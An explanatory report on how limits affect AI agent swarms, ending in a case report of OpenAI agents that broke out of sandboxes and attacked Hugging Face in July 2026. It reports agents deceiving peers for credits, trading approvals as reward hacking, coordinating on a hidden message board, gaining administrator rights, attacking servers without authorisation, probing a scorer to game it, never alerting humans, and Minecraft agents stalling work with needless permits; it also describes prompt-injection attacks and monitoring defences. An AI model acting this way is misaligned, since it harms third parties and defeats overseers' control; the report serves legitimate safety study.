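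The agents could write to one another, keep diaries, search the internet, vote on new rules and propose new tools. Software enforced some limits, such as the rule that agents could vote only at the town hall. But every agent had tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings, and the bans on violence, theft and arson were only instructions in the tools' descriptions. The experiment therefore measured how often agents break rules that they are able to break.

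| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Punches, thefts and arson, as a share of actions | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | About 1.4% | 12 |

(The mixed town's 1.4% is an estimate from the counts and rates that the paper gives for each model.)

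According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, all the Gemini agents survived despite 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts. All the Grok agents died within four days, after 183 crimes. The GPT agents broke few rules, but they hardly coordinated, never cast a vote, and all died. A low violation rate is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, since a group can achieve it by doing very little.

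The Claude town was the clearest case of agents cooperating well. Its agents voted 332 times on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to their constitution. But they may have agreed too readily. They cast 98% of their votes in favour, and anything above 85% counts as rubber-stamping on the paper's scale. This is harmless while the proposals are good, but it would also help a bad proposal pass.

The peaceful Claude agents also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent it one, while the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. No researcher told the agents to do this, although the simulation gave them a motive by making credits scarce and shutdown possible. A company that tested these agents only for forbidden actions would have found no violations.

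### How much of the misconduct was real

The researchers had another model screen every logged action for deception, then checked each flag against the town's records. The records confirmed 39 of the 81 flags. Another 11 came from deception experiments that the agents had openly declared, 14 were false alarms, and 17 could not be checked. In some of the false alarms, the screening model mistook an agent's truthful report of another agent's theft or arson for a fabrication. Penalizing agents on the basis of such flags would punish those that report misconduct. The September claims about deception need the same kind of check before anyone uses them to judge how common deception is.

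The audit confirmed even less of the apparent collusion. The Grok agents alone made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but only two vote trades across all five towns matched the voting and payment records. One was a swap of votes without money. In the other, the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the credits. No bribe succeeded, because the promised payment never arrived, the target voted the other way, or the money was returned.

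So the agents often proposed corrupt bargains but almost never completed them. This may not last, because completing a bargain requires agents to keep track of promises and deliver on them, and the cheap models in the May run may have been bad at that. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to be better at cooperating unnoticed, and the stronger Claude model in the September run sent disguised messages, which fits that expectation. However, the two runs measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether collusion increased.

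False beliefs spread without any attacker. In the mixed town, agents proposed creating a new member called Lux. The town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, but no new agent appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing anyway. They passed a welcome protocol and a law about preserving the town's founding history, and two of them published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything. As with the imaginary contact list in the AI Village, agents acted on a false shared record without checking it.

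### Whether bad company corrupts good agents

Nitta told the press that agents which had been predictable among their own kind became less predictable in the mixed town, which he called particularly concerning. The Claude agents did commit violations there after committing none in their own town, but only three in 8,168 actions, all by one of the two Claude agents.

The Grok agents' violation rate changed far more and in the opposite direction, falling from 4.6% when they were among themselves to 0.4% in the mixed town. They committed ten violations in 2,277 actions there, compared with about 105 expected at the old rate. The Gemini agents' rate also fell, from 5.3% to 4.2%, although two of them accounted for 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations.

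Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They conclude that a safety test of one model in isolation is incomplete. This is sensible, but their data support it only loosely. The Grok-only town collapsed in four days, so its 4.6% figure describes agents in a crisis, and better conditions may explain the improvement elsewhere more than better neighbours do. They also describe the neighbours inconsistently, crediting a "low-violation majority" with restraining the Grok agents but later praising the Claude pair for good work amid a "high-violation majority". By their own counts, eight of the ten agents broke few rules. The researchers do ask readers to treat these comparisons as illustrations and not as causal findings.

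In the September run, the Qwen and DeepSeek agents saved cautiously and used their town's central bank more than the others did, and La Nación reports that they kept these habits in the mixed town. Some of a model's traits probably change with its surroundings and others do not, in which case a company would have to test the traits it cares about in the mixture of models it plans to run.

The Claude pair also did good work, though such experiments tend to become known for their fires. On the twelfth day, one of the two agents published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. The agent stated four predictions in advance, with probabilities, and cited four earlier papers by agents in the town, including one by the other Claude agent. Nobody had assigned the research. Akkil and colleagues don't vouch for the analysis's figures, but they reasonably point out that an hour-long test would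 never have revealed such a collaboration. They want evaluations to measure useful behaviour as well as violations.

### Markets and live accounts

It is hard to say how well the agents in these towns should have done, because there is no known standard for measures such as the number of constitutional articles a town needs. Microsoft Research avoided this problem in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for studying agents that buy and sell. The agents search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and complete purchases. The researchers invented the consumers and businesses, so they know what each customer wants and what each business offers. They can therefore compare the agents' results with what ideal agents would have achieved and with what a market without agents would have achieved.

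The yardsticks help to show whether a bad outcome was due to the agent or to the information it had. Suppose a customer's agent books the wrong restaurant. The agent was at fault only if ideal agents with the same information would have found a better one. The environment also examines manipulation, which an attacker induces, separately from bias, which an agent shows unprompted. A filter against tricks would help an agent that picks a worse restaurant because the owner's message contained a trick, but not one that always picks the first restaurant on the list.

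*Agents of Chaos* (2026) was less controlled than a simulation but used more realistic tools. Its researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices. Four agents shared one chat server and two shared another, where they could talk to their owners and to other agents. They had lasting memory and their own email accounts. They answered routine messages alone and were supposed to refer suspicious ones to a human. They had unrestricted access to the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

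The agents had a great deal of authority and hardly any enforced limits. Even the limits in their instructions were weak, because an agent could rewrite those instructions. The set-up resembles the free version of the 200 invoice agents more than the tight one, and many hobbyists run assistants in a similar way. Tests on such agents are good for finding out what strangers can talk them into, but a failure among them is weak evidence about agents whose software blocks the action in question. The agents were also less self-sufficient than their permissions suggest, since they needed a lot of human help just to open their email accounts.

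### From a simulated town to a company

The ledger in the May run shows that agents which never steal or fight may still deceive one another for credits. One confirmed case is enough to establish that this is possible, however unrealistic the town may be. Anyone who designs limits for a swarm can therefore ask what would happen if their own agents did the same.

Simulations can also show what makes a behaviour more frequent, if researchers change one condition at a time and repeat the run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general pattern, but their figures come from one run per town. Ten agents who live together for two weeks also influence one another, so a town is closer to one observation than to ten. The forbidden contact in September is therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. If the eight towns had been repeats of the same experiment,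 and the behaviour had appeared in one of them, its true frequency could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3% and 53% of towns.

Simulations cannot show how often agents will misbehave in real use. That depends on how often they misbehave in a given situation, which an experiment can estimate, and on how often the situation arises, which in a simulation the experimenter chooses. Suppose an experiment finds that agents fall for half of all malicious messages. At that rate, a company that receives one such message a month would have six incidents a year, while a company that receives ten a day would have 1,825.

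It isn't clear whether the simulated towns exaggerate or understate the danger. Their agents had a tool for arson and died when they ran out of credits, unlike agents in a real accounting department, and a model may treat such a world as a game or a story. On the other hand, the towns had only ten agents each, and the phishing came from researchers, while criminals would keep improving a message until it worked. The results therefore can't be treated as a worst case or a best case.

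In the May run, the towns diverged within the first week, and by then their final outcomes were largely settled. If real swarms behave similarly, companies could use a short trial to predict problems that would take weeks to develop. The manufacturer with 200 invoice agents could run them for a week on a copy of its accounting system, with invented suppliers and a few planted false invoices. It would probably learn more from that trial than from simulated towns.

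## Experiments: what tighter and looser limits do to safety and results

A company that tests its agents on a copy of its accounting system can also change their limits between runs and compare the damage done and the work completed. Few published studies have made this comparison, and most of them tested a single assistant or a small team rather than a swarm. Still, their results agree that software is good at blocking actions an agent has no permission to take but much worse at stopping it from misusing the permissions it has. Checks that try to prevent misuse also often get in the way of ordinary work.

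### PyBot: refused access and traded approvals

Hugging Face observed limits under heavy load in an experiment called PyBot, which ran from 5 to 13 November 2026. Agents wrote code, reviewed each other's changes and sent about 175,000 messages. The project accepted more than 8,500 changes, about one for every 20 messages. Patiño, Tunstall, Burtenshaw and von Werra reported the results on 25 November.

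Each agent worked under limits, and two of the project's safeguards were tested in practice. The server refused a request for administrator access, which generally lets its holder change other users' permissions and switch off rules. Peer review worked less well because some agents traded approvals, accepting another agent's change in return for approval of their own.

The difference comes from who or what makes the decision. The server enforced the limit, so neither a good argument nor repeated requests would have changed its response. Such a limit can still fail, for example if an agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file, but it doesn't depend on the agents' good judgement.

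Software can require an approval for every change, but it can't detect whether the reviewer read the change, so peer review depends largely on reviewers doing so. Agents can satisfy the rule by trading approvals. At the error rates assumed earlier for a worker and one checker, one change in 10,000 goes in with an undetected error. If reviewers approve half of all changes without reading them, the figure rises to about one in 1,800. Review has then lost most of its value, even though every change still has an approval on record.

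Agents can behave this way without wanting to cause harm. If their task is to get changes accepted, trading approvals is a quick way to do it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In Emergence AI's simulated towns, agents often proposed corrupt bargains but almost never completed them. Trading approvals is an easier bargain to complete, because both sides offer the same thing and can deliver it at once.

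Human review was hardly practical at this volume. At ten minutes per change, 8,500 changes would have needed about 20 people working eight hours a day for all nine days. Hugging Face had already faced this problem with its own software. Its *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company's Transformers code library was receiving more proposed changes a day than a human team could review, most of them from coding agents.

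PyBot studied one set of limits in use and did not compare it with a looser set, so it can't show how much worse the agents would have behaved with more freedom. A refused request shows only that the limit worked on that occasion. The cases in which agents traded approvals are more informative because the agents did so without an attacker's help. A company that relies on one agent to approve another's work should assume that its own agents could do the same.

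### An assistant that finished more tasks with tighter limits

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, claim that restrictions made their AI assistant more useful, contrary to a common argument for looser limits. They tested the assistant in a working business application that serves several organisations, each with its own users and records.

Their limits are typed action contracts. For every action, such as changing a customer's address, the application's developers specify the required fields, the valid values and the permission the user needs. The model sees only the actions that its current user may perform, and it can propose an action but can't carry it out. Software checks the proposal against the contract, asks a person to confirm sensitive steps, and hands the action to the application, which applies its own rules before changing any record.

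The study compared three conditions: people working by hand, the assistant with the full set of limits, and the assistant with some safety layers switched off. The 25 trials covered seven kinds of failure, including actions the user had no right to take, missing information and records with similar names. With the full limits, the assistant completed 23 of 25 tasks and took no unsafe actions. The two tasks it failed left the application's records unchanged. With fewer limits, it completed only 17.

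The application blocked most of the dangerous actions even with those layers switched off, because it still checked users' permissions. Two errors got past it, both cases where the assistant changed the wrong record. The application accepted these changes because the user had permission to make such changes and the requests were correctly formed. The invoice agents would make the same mistake if they paid the wrong one of two suppliers with nearly identical names. The full system guards against this by listing the possible matches and asking the user to choose, which works only if a person is there to answer.

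These results weakly support the claim that more freedom produced more failure. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap of six or more tasks about 7% of the time. The safety difference, two unsafe actions against none, is even less conclusive. With no unsafe actions in 25 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. Sohail and Haider argue that some of their protections don't need statistical evidence, because code that hides a forbidden action will hide it every time. That is reasonable for the permission checks, provided the code has no bugs, but it doesn't apply to the assistant's choice between two similar customers.

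Differences in error messages may also explain the gap. When the full system rejected a proposal, it identified the error, such as an empty required field, and the model corrected it in fewer turns. The looser version returned generic errors, and the model either retried without information about what to fix or reported a success that had not occurred. The model therefore had less information as well as more freedom in the looser version. A cleaner test would give both versions the same error messages and let only one proceed despite the errors.

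The distinction between the block and the explanation may not matter much to a company, since a good check can provide both. It matters for the broader argument about autonomy, because an unrestricted agent with good error messages might have done just as well. The system's developers also ran the test, using the kinds of failure that the system was built to handle, so its 23 successes in 25 trials are a poor guide to how often the assistant would succeed in ordinary work.

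The limits may have slowed the assistant. Both versions were 13 to 18 times faster than people working by hand, and the fully limited version, at 13.5 times, was near the bottom of that range. Even if the looser version was 18 times faster, the limits would have reduced the time saved only slightly.

Two other systems that Sohail and Haider review fit their argument. Progent, a language for writing precise permission rules, cut attacks on agents to zero in several benchmarks without making the agents less useful. Agent-C makes agents act in a safe order, such as confirming a user's identity before opening the user's data. Its agents always followed the order and also did better at their tasks. Limits can apparently improve an agent's work when they rule out steps that would have failed anyway.

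### Checks that read what agents write

Permission rules can't catch a harmful request that uses only permitted actions. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues at Oracle (2026) try to catch such requests by having a separate model read what the agents do and write. Their system can allow an action, block it, ask the user to confirm it, or send the agent feedback. If several checks disagree, the system applies the strictest verdict.

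In one MAS-Guard example, a database agent retrieves statistics and an email agent sends out a summary. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database to send private records to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. MAS-Guard has three chances to stop it. Checks inside each agent look for instructions in the text it reads and test whether its next action fits what the user wanted. Fixed rules in code govern which agents may write to each other, in what format and with which capabilities. Finally, a model compares each message with a written description of the agent's role.

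The researchers tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks, four with groups of agents and two with single agents. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 27.1% to 30.9% of cases, depending on which of three models ran the agents. With MAS-Guard, the rate fell to 4.8% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 8.8% for Grok-4.3, reductions of 71.5% to 86.3%.

Those averages overstate the benefit for groups of agents. Over a third of the attacks came from one single-agent benchmark, in which the attacker tries to make a model waste effort on a decoy puzzle. MAS-Guard stopped all of these attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra, which accounts for more than half of that model's total improvement. On the four group benchmarks together, the share of attacks that succeeded against the same model fell from about 14% to 5%, which is still a large reduction of roughly 64%.

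The value of that protection depends on how often an attacker can try. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding after about two independent attempts at a success rate of 27.1%, and after about 14 at 4.8%. Someone who sends malicious invoices to 200 agents could make 14 attempts in a minute, so a company would still need to limit what a successful attack can do.

Kachuee and colleagues also switched the three kinds of check on and off for GPT-5.6-Terra. The fixed rules alone barely helped, lowering the success rate from 27.1% to 26.4%, which is within the margin of error. Reading the messages between agents lowered it to 21.7%, and the checks inside each agent lowered it to 7.8%.

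These results don't show that rules in code are useless, because most of the attacks obeyed the rules. In one education case, someone asked for a quiz for one student and then widened the request to the individual records of all students. Every message followed a permitted route in a permitted format. The checks inside the agent also let the request pass, and only the model that compared it with the agent's role blocked it. The fixed rules in the study also left out sandboxes and ordinary access controls, which Kachuee and colleagues say remain necessary. PyBot's server blocked an action outside an agent's permissions, whereas most of these attacks relied on agents misusing permissions they already had.

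The study provides some of the best evidence on how much protection reduces agents' usefulness, because it tested eight other defences on the same tasks. The researchers counted a defence as preserving usefulness if the agents using it scored within the margin of error of the unprotected agents' score on harmless tasks.

| Defence (agents running GPT-5.6-Terra) | How it works | Successful attacks | Preserved usefulness? |
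|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.1% | |
| MAS-Guard | Combines checks on agents, routes and messages | 4.8% | Yes |
| FIDES | Keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans | 8.2% | No |
| Delimiter | Marks untrusted text | 9.0% | No |
| ToolSafe | Judges each use of a tool | 10.6% | No |
| AgentDoG | Audits the record of an agent's actions | 13.0% | No |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | Later version of AgentDoG | 19.1% | No |
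| LlamaFirewall | Combines checks on prompts, goals and code | 22.1% | Yes |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's instructions | 26.3% | Yes |
| ACI-Sentinel | Filters out irrelevant output | 27.8% | No |

Apart from MAS-Guard, every defence that more than halved successful attacks also made the agents less useful. The two other defences that preserved usefulness stopped few attacks. The trade-off is clearest with FIDES, which stopped every attack in a benchmark on leaks of private information, but an agent that never sees untrusted data will struggle with a task that depends on reading it.

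MAS-Guard appears to avoid the trade-off, though perhaps not completely. With 1,850 harmless tasks, a loss of up to about two percentage points could fall within the margin of error. For the 200 invoice agents, which might process 9,600 invoices in an eight-hour day, two points would mean almost 200 more invoices for the clerks. The researchers tested their own system and didn't measure whether agents finished their legitimate work while under attack. An independent test would be useful before anyone assumes that this kind of protection barely reduces the work agents complete.

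Someone also has to describe the agents' roles, a task Kachuee and colleagues gave to a coding agent. They warn that a loose description lets unsafe behaviour through, while a strict one blocks legitimate work. MAS-Guard can check only the messages going to and from an outside agent, such as a supplier's. If an attacker has already taken over that agent's memory, the manufacturer may see nothing wrong until the agent acts.

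### The same model with and without its usual limits

Researchers often remove a model's protections to find out what it can do, and OpenAI had done so before the July incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident as a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, speaking to CBS News, compared removing the guardrails to taking handcuffs off a group of prisoners. If the usual protections would have prevented the attack, the incident is weaker evidence against the agents that companies use.

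In a later test, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from its commercial products made its model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is the largest effect of any limit in these studies, and it suggests that a model can behave very differently in a bare test environment than in a finished product. But the result is preliminary and comes from the developer, which has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests suggest.

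The comparison also changed the system prompt and the harness at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. A system prompt only instructs the model to stay within limits, while a harness can enforce them. If the reduction came mostly from the prompt, a persuasive message from another agent might undo it, whereas a reduction that came mostly from the harness should last longer. A company that writes its own instructions or uses its own harness can't assume that it will get the same reduction.

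The risk that remains after a 100-fold reduction also depends on the original attack rate and the number of agents. Suppose an unprotected agent attacks infrastructure in one run out of ten and a protected one does so in one run out of 1,000. With 1,200 protected agents acting independently, the chance of at least one attack would still be about 70%. If the unprotected rate were one in 10,000, the same reduction would bring that chance to about 0.1%. These estimates leave out the possibility that one agent persuades the rest to attack.

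The original rate also changes with the model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on UK AI Security Institute simulations in which OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous hacking requests) were switched off. GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that replaces its model therefore needs to retest its limits, even if it changes nothing else.

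### Which work gains from more agents

Capping the number of agents is another kind of limit, and a company loses little by keeping the number low if extra agents would not help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when extra agents help by comparing single agents with four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that report to a coordinator, agents that talk to one another as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The experiments covered 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and a fixed computing budget.

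The type of task mattered most. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On tasks where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. On web search, teams whose agents talked as equals scored 9.2% higher than a single agent, while teams with a coordinator scored only slightly higher.

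Messages between agents use up part of a fixed budget, leaving less for the task. Agents can spend most of their budget on their own parts when the work divides cleanly, but otherwise they have to keep explaining to one another what they have done, and details can get lost each time. Teams also helped less where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, presumably because fewer mistakes remained to fix.

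Coordination also affected the spread of errors. Agents working separately multiplied errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, because nothing caught a mistake before it reached the result. With a coordinator, the factor was 4.4. These figures are best read as a ranking, because the single agents failed too often for any team to give 17 times as many wrong final answers. A coordinated team produced more errors than a single agent but far fewer than agents working without any checks.

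This complicates the theoretical argument that agents are safer when they can check one another. The coordinator's advantage depends on its judgement, and any mistake it makes when dividing the work passes to all the agents. The coordinator would be a natural place to limit the group, but also an attractive target for an attacker.

The findings come from small teams and 2025 models, so the 45% figure may not apply to today's models. The fixed budget is a more important limitation. It makes the comparison fair, but companies usually start a swarm to use more computing power and finish sooner. A team that wastes half its budget on messages may still be worth having if it finishes the work in an hour instead of a week.

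A large group of agents is close to ideal for processing several hundred separate invoices. It is less suited to closing the manufacturer's books at the end of the year, because the accounts have to balance at each stage before the next one begins. Limiting that job to one agent would reduce risk and probably improve the result.

Later projects support the idea that divisible work benefits most. *The Gemma Challenge and the Case for Agent Collabs*, by Patiño, Tunstall and colleagues, describes a collaboration in which more than 100 agents and humans made Google's Gemma 4 model run five times faster in six days. Participants in such a project can try different ideas at the same time, and anyone can measure whether the model got faster. Useless contributions are therefore easier to reject than in PyBot, where a reviewer had to judge changes. But agents and people worked together, so the result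 doesn't show what the agents would have achieved alone. It also doesn't show how far one agent would have got with the same budget.

People who build swarms are also cautious about the benefits. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, a guide to training groups of agents, kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026) warn that such systems are hard to get working because every added agent changes the budget, the system's complexity and the information the other agents receive.

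### Fifty agents waiting for permission

Agents can also limit themselves so much that they get very little done. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours with the task of building a thriving civilisation. The agents could send private messages and share files, but they were given no leader or procedures. They sent about 5,900 messages, wrote rules, permits and a ledger of food rations, and spent most of their time in crowded shelters with little to eat.

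The 50 agents cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. According to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, 46 of the other 49 agents then sent their first message to an agent called Ada, whose name came first in the directory, and she became their leader without an election. After nightfall, monsters killed 22 characters before the twentieth minute. Ada ordered the others to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received a short task.

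The agents then made many more rules. Four agents took eleven minutes to decide who could put one piece of fertiliser on one wheat plant. Some asked for permission before clearing grass. When one agent threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent and a third ate it, the group investigated and banned throwing food. The word "throw" had appeared in seven messages before the incident and appeared in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings.

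This was one run with one model, without a comparison group that had no leader or permits, so the agents might have starved anyway. But the approvals clearly took time that the agents could have spent finding food. The researchers recognised the pattern from coding agents, which also fixate on a role or a step and grow overcautious once something looks risky.

The caution was also out of proportion to the danger. A character that died lost its equipment but came back immediately, so a failed expedition did little harm, while hours of waiting used up food that the colony could not replace. The agents would probably have done better if they had been free to explore, farm and fish without asking, with a rule only for the shared food supply. A company faces a similar choice when its agents wait for approval to save a draft that anyone could delete.

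## Case report: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a security test, although many of them had reasoned that this was outside their task. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The attack is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and outside researchers published their own account the same day.

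### Who investigated and what they could see

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July but gave few details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for the details of the hack to be released for others to study. OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also admitted three independent researchers to the investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

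The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, only the first of which OpenAI had planned. During the second, Wijk and colleagues found signs that their roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked, estimated the share at roughly 30%, and then provided a much larger set. This gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They drew 100 messages at random and traced 99 to agents in their set, so the set is probably missing little of what the agents wrote to one another on the board.

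METR took no payment, though the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. It withheld some numbers and details of how it had trained the main model, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. The agreed scope was a more serious restriction because it excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective and how well OpenAI had investigated, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those subjects.

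The researchers also had far more material than they could read. Reading the 63,000 or so short messages at 30 seconds each would have taken one person about 525 hours, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. So they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the researchers overlooked for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the analysis agents lying but aren't confident they would have noticed if they had. The message count comes from text searches and is fairly reliable, but the number of attackers and all the findings about motives depend on a model's reading of the transcripts.

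### A test for agents working alone

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and use security flaws. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string called a flag. To measure the limit of its models' abilities, OpenAI switched off its filters against dangerous hacking requests and let some agents use much more computing power than its customers get. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its commercial products, and no monitor read their reasoning.

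After restarting its tests on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection. Because agents sometimes need to install software, OpenAI let them all use one internal store of software packages. The store could reach the internet, and agents could see traces of what others had fetched from it. Every agent's isolation therefore depended on this shared store, which its makers, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, had not designed to keep users apart.

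About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

### From a missing file to an attack

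The first message between agents was a note left in the package store on 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach, and the note asked any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes of this kind and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to get onto the internet, partly with information from the notes. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes.

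Erasing the notes did not change the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board existed. On 8 July, the model's agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store. One agent that could not solve its task asked the others for ideas, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The speed of this growth depended on how many agents were stuck as well as how persuasive the messages were, because agents came across the board while searching the store for a way out of their own difficulties.

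On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details openly available on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private information from one of Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. According to OpenAI, they went from running commands on a single server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories.

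A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

By then OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's own systems. A security alert there on 19 July started an investigation, which on 20 July led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had missed the attack while it was happening and for six days afterwards.

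Some of the agents active on 19 July ran a different research model. They regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left in the store. Stopping a swarm's agents is therefore not enough to end its influence if later agents can read what the stopped agents wrote.

### How the group worked

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 active on it when the attack escalated, over 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly.

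Nobody had appointed a leader. The agent that started the board was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. While this second agent was active, it issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the second agent. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, and activity dropped after these coordinators stopped running. A large number of ordinary members stopped at the same moment, so we can't tell from this case which loss caused the drop, or whether a company could halt a swarm by removing its coordinators.

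The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent that wanted to replace another's missing file announced a countdown and went ahead only when no one objected. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step, which was too short for any of them to answer. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

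Some agents took part in experiments that could crash their own run or ruin their chance of completing their task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer announced its experiment and never posted again, and the other agents warned against repeating the experiment. Another volunteer, which still had a very large budget, worried about giving up its own chance but agreed after other agents urged it to make the sacrifice. Wijk and colleagues found many agents reasoning about what would help their "peers" or the "collective", and hardly any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

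This willingness is a problem for any safeguard that works by threatening an agent's own success, such as the bond that Tomašev and colleagues propose. A bond deters an agent that still expects to get it back, but many of the volunteers believed they had already failed.

The group was also disorganised. Its leading coordinator complained of too many duplicate efforts. Another agent protested that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work. Agents repeatedly claimed to have found patterns in their sandbox restarts, but new restarts contradicted these claims. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved some things that no single agent could have, but they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped. The group had not reached its main goal by 13 July.

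The attack only partly fits the theory of pooled discoveries. The board spread each discovery to hundreds of agents within hours, and the search for login details began with a request posted there. But one agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face. A persistent agent with enough time might have got that far alone.

A few agents refused to take part in some or all of the attack. One concluded that the others' activity was malicious and stayed away. Another kept exploring Hugging Face's systems but would not restart or delete the company's machines. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. So the models' ethics training still had some effect, but it rarely stopped an agent from joining the attack.

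No agent alerted a human. The researchers searched all their transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, while others saw nobody to report to and did not look for a way to reach someone. An agent's refusal was therefore of little use to OpenAI, because it left no warning that anybody would read.

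### The scoring check that did not exist

Most of the agents didn't need to steal the answers to their test. Within hours of the board's first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and fail them if they hadn't. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published before the two reports came out, instead described the agents as hacking into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

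OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks. The agents spent days looking for ways to satisfy or deceive the nonexistent check, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that accompanied the technical report, concedes that none of this improved their score.

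The evidence about motives is less exact. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. It labelled 21 as wanting to help other agents. When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, and the true mix of motives remains uncertain.

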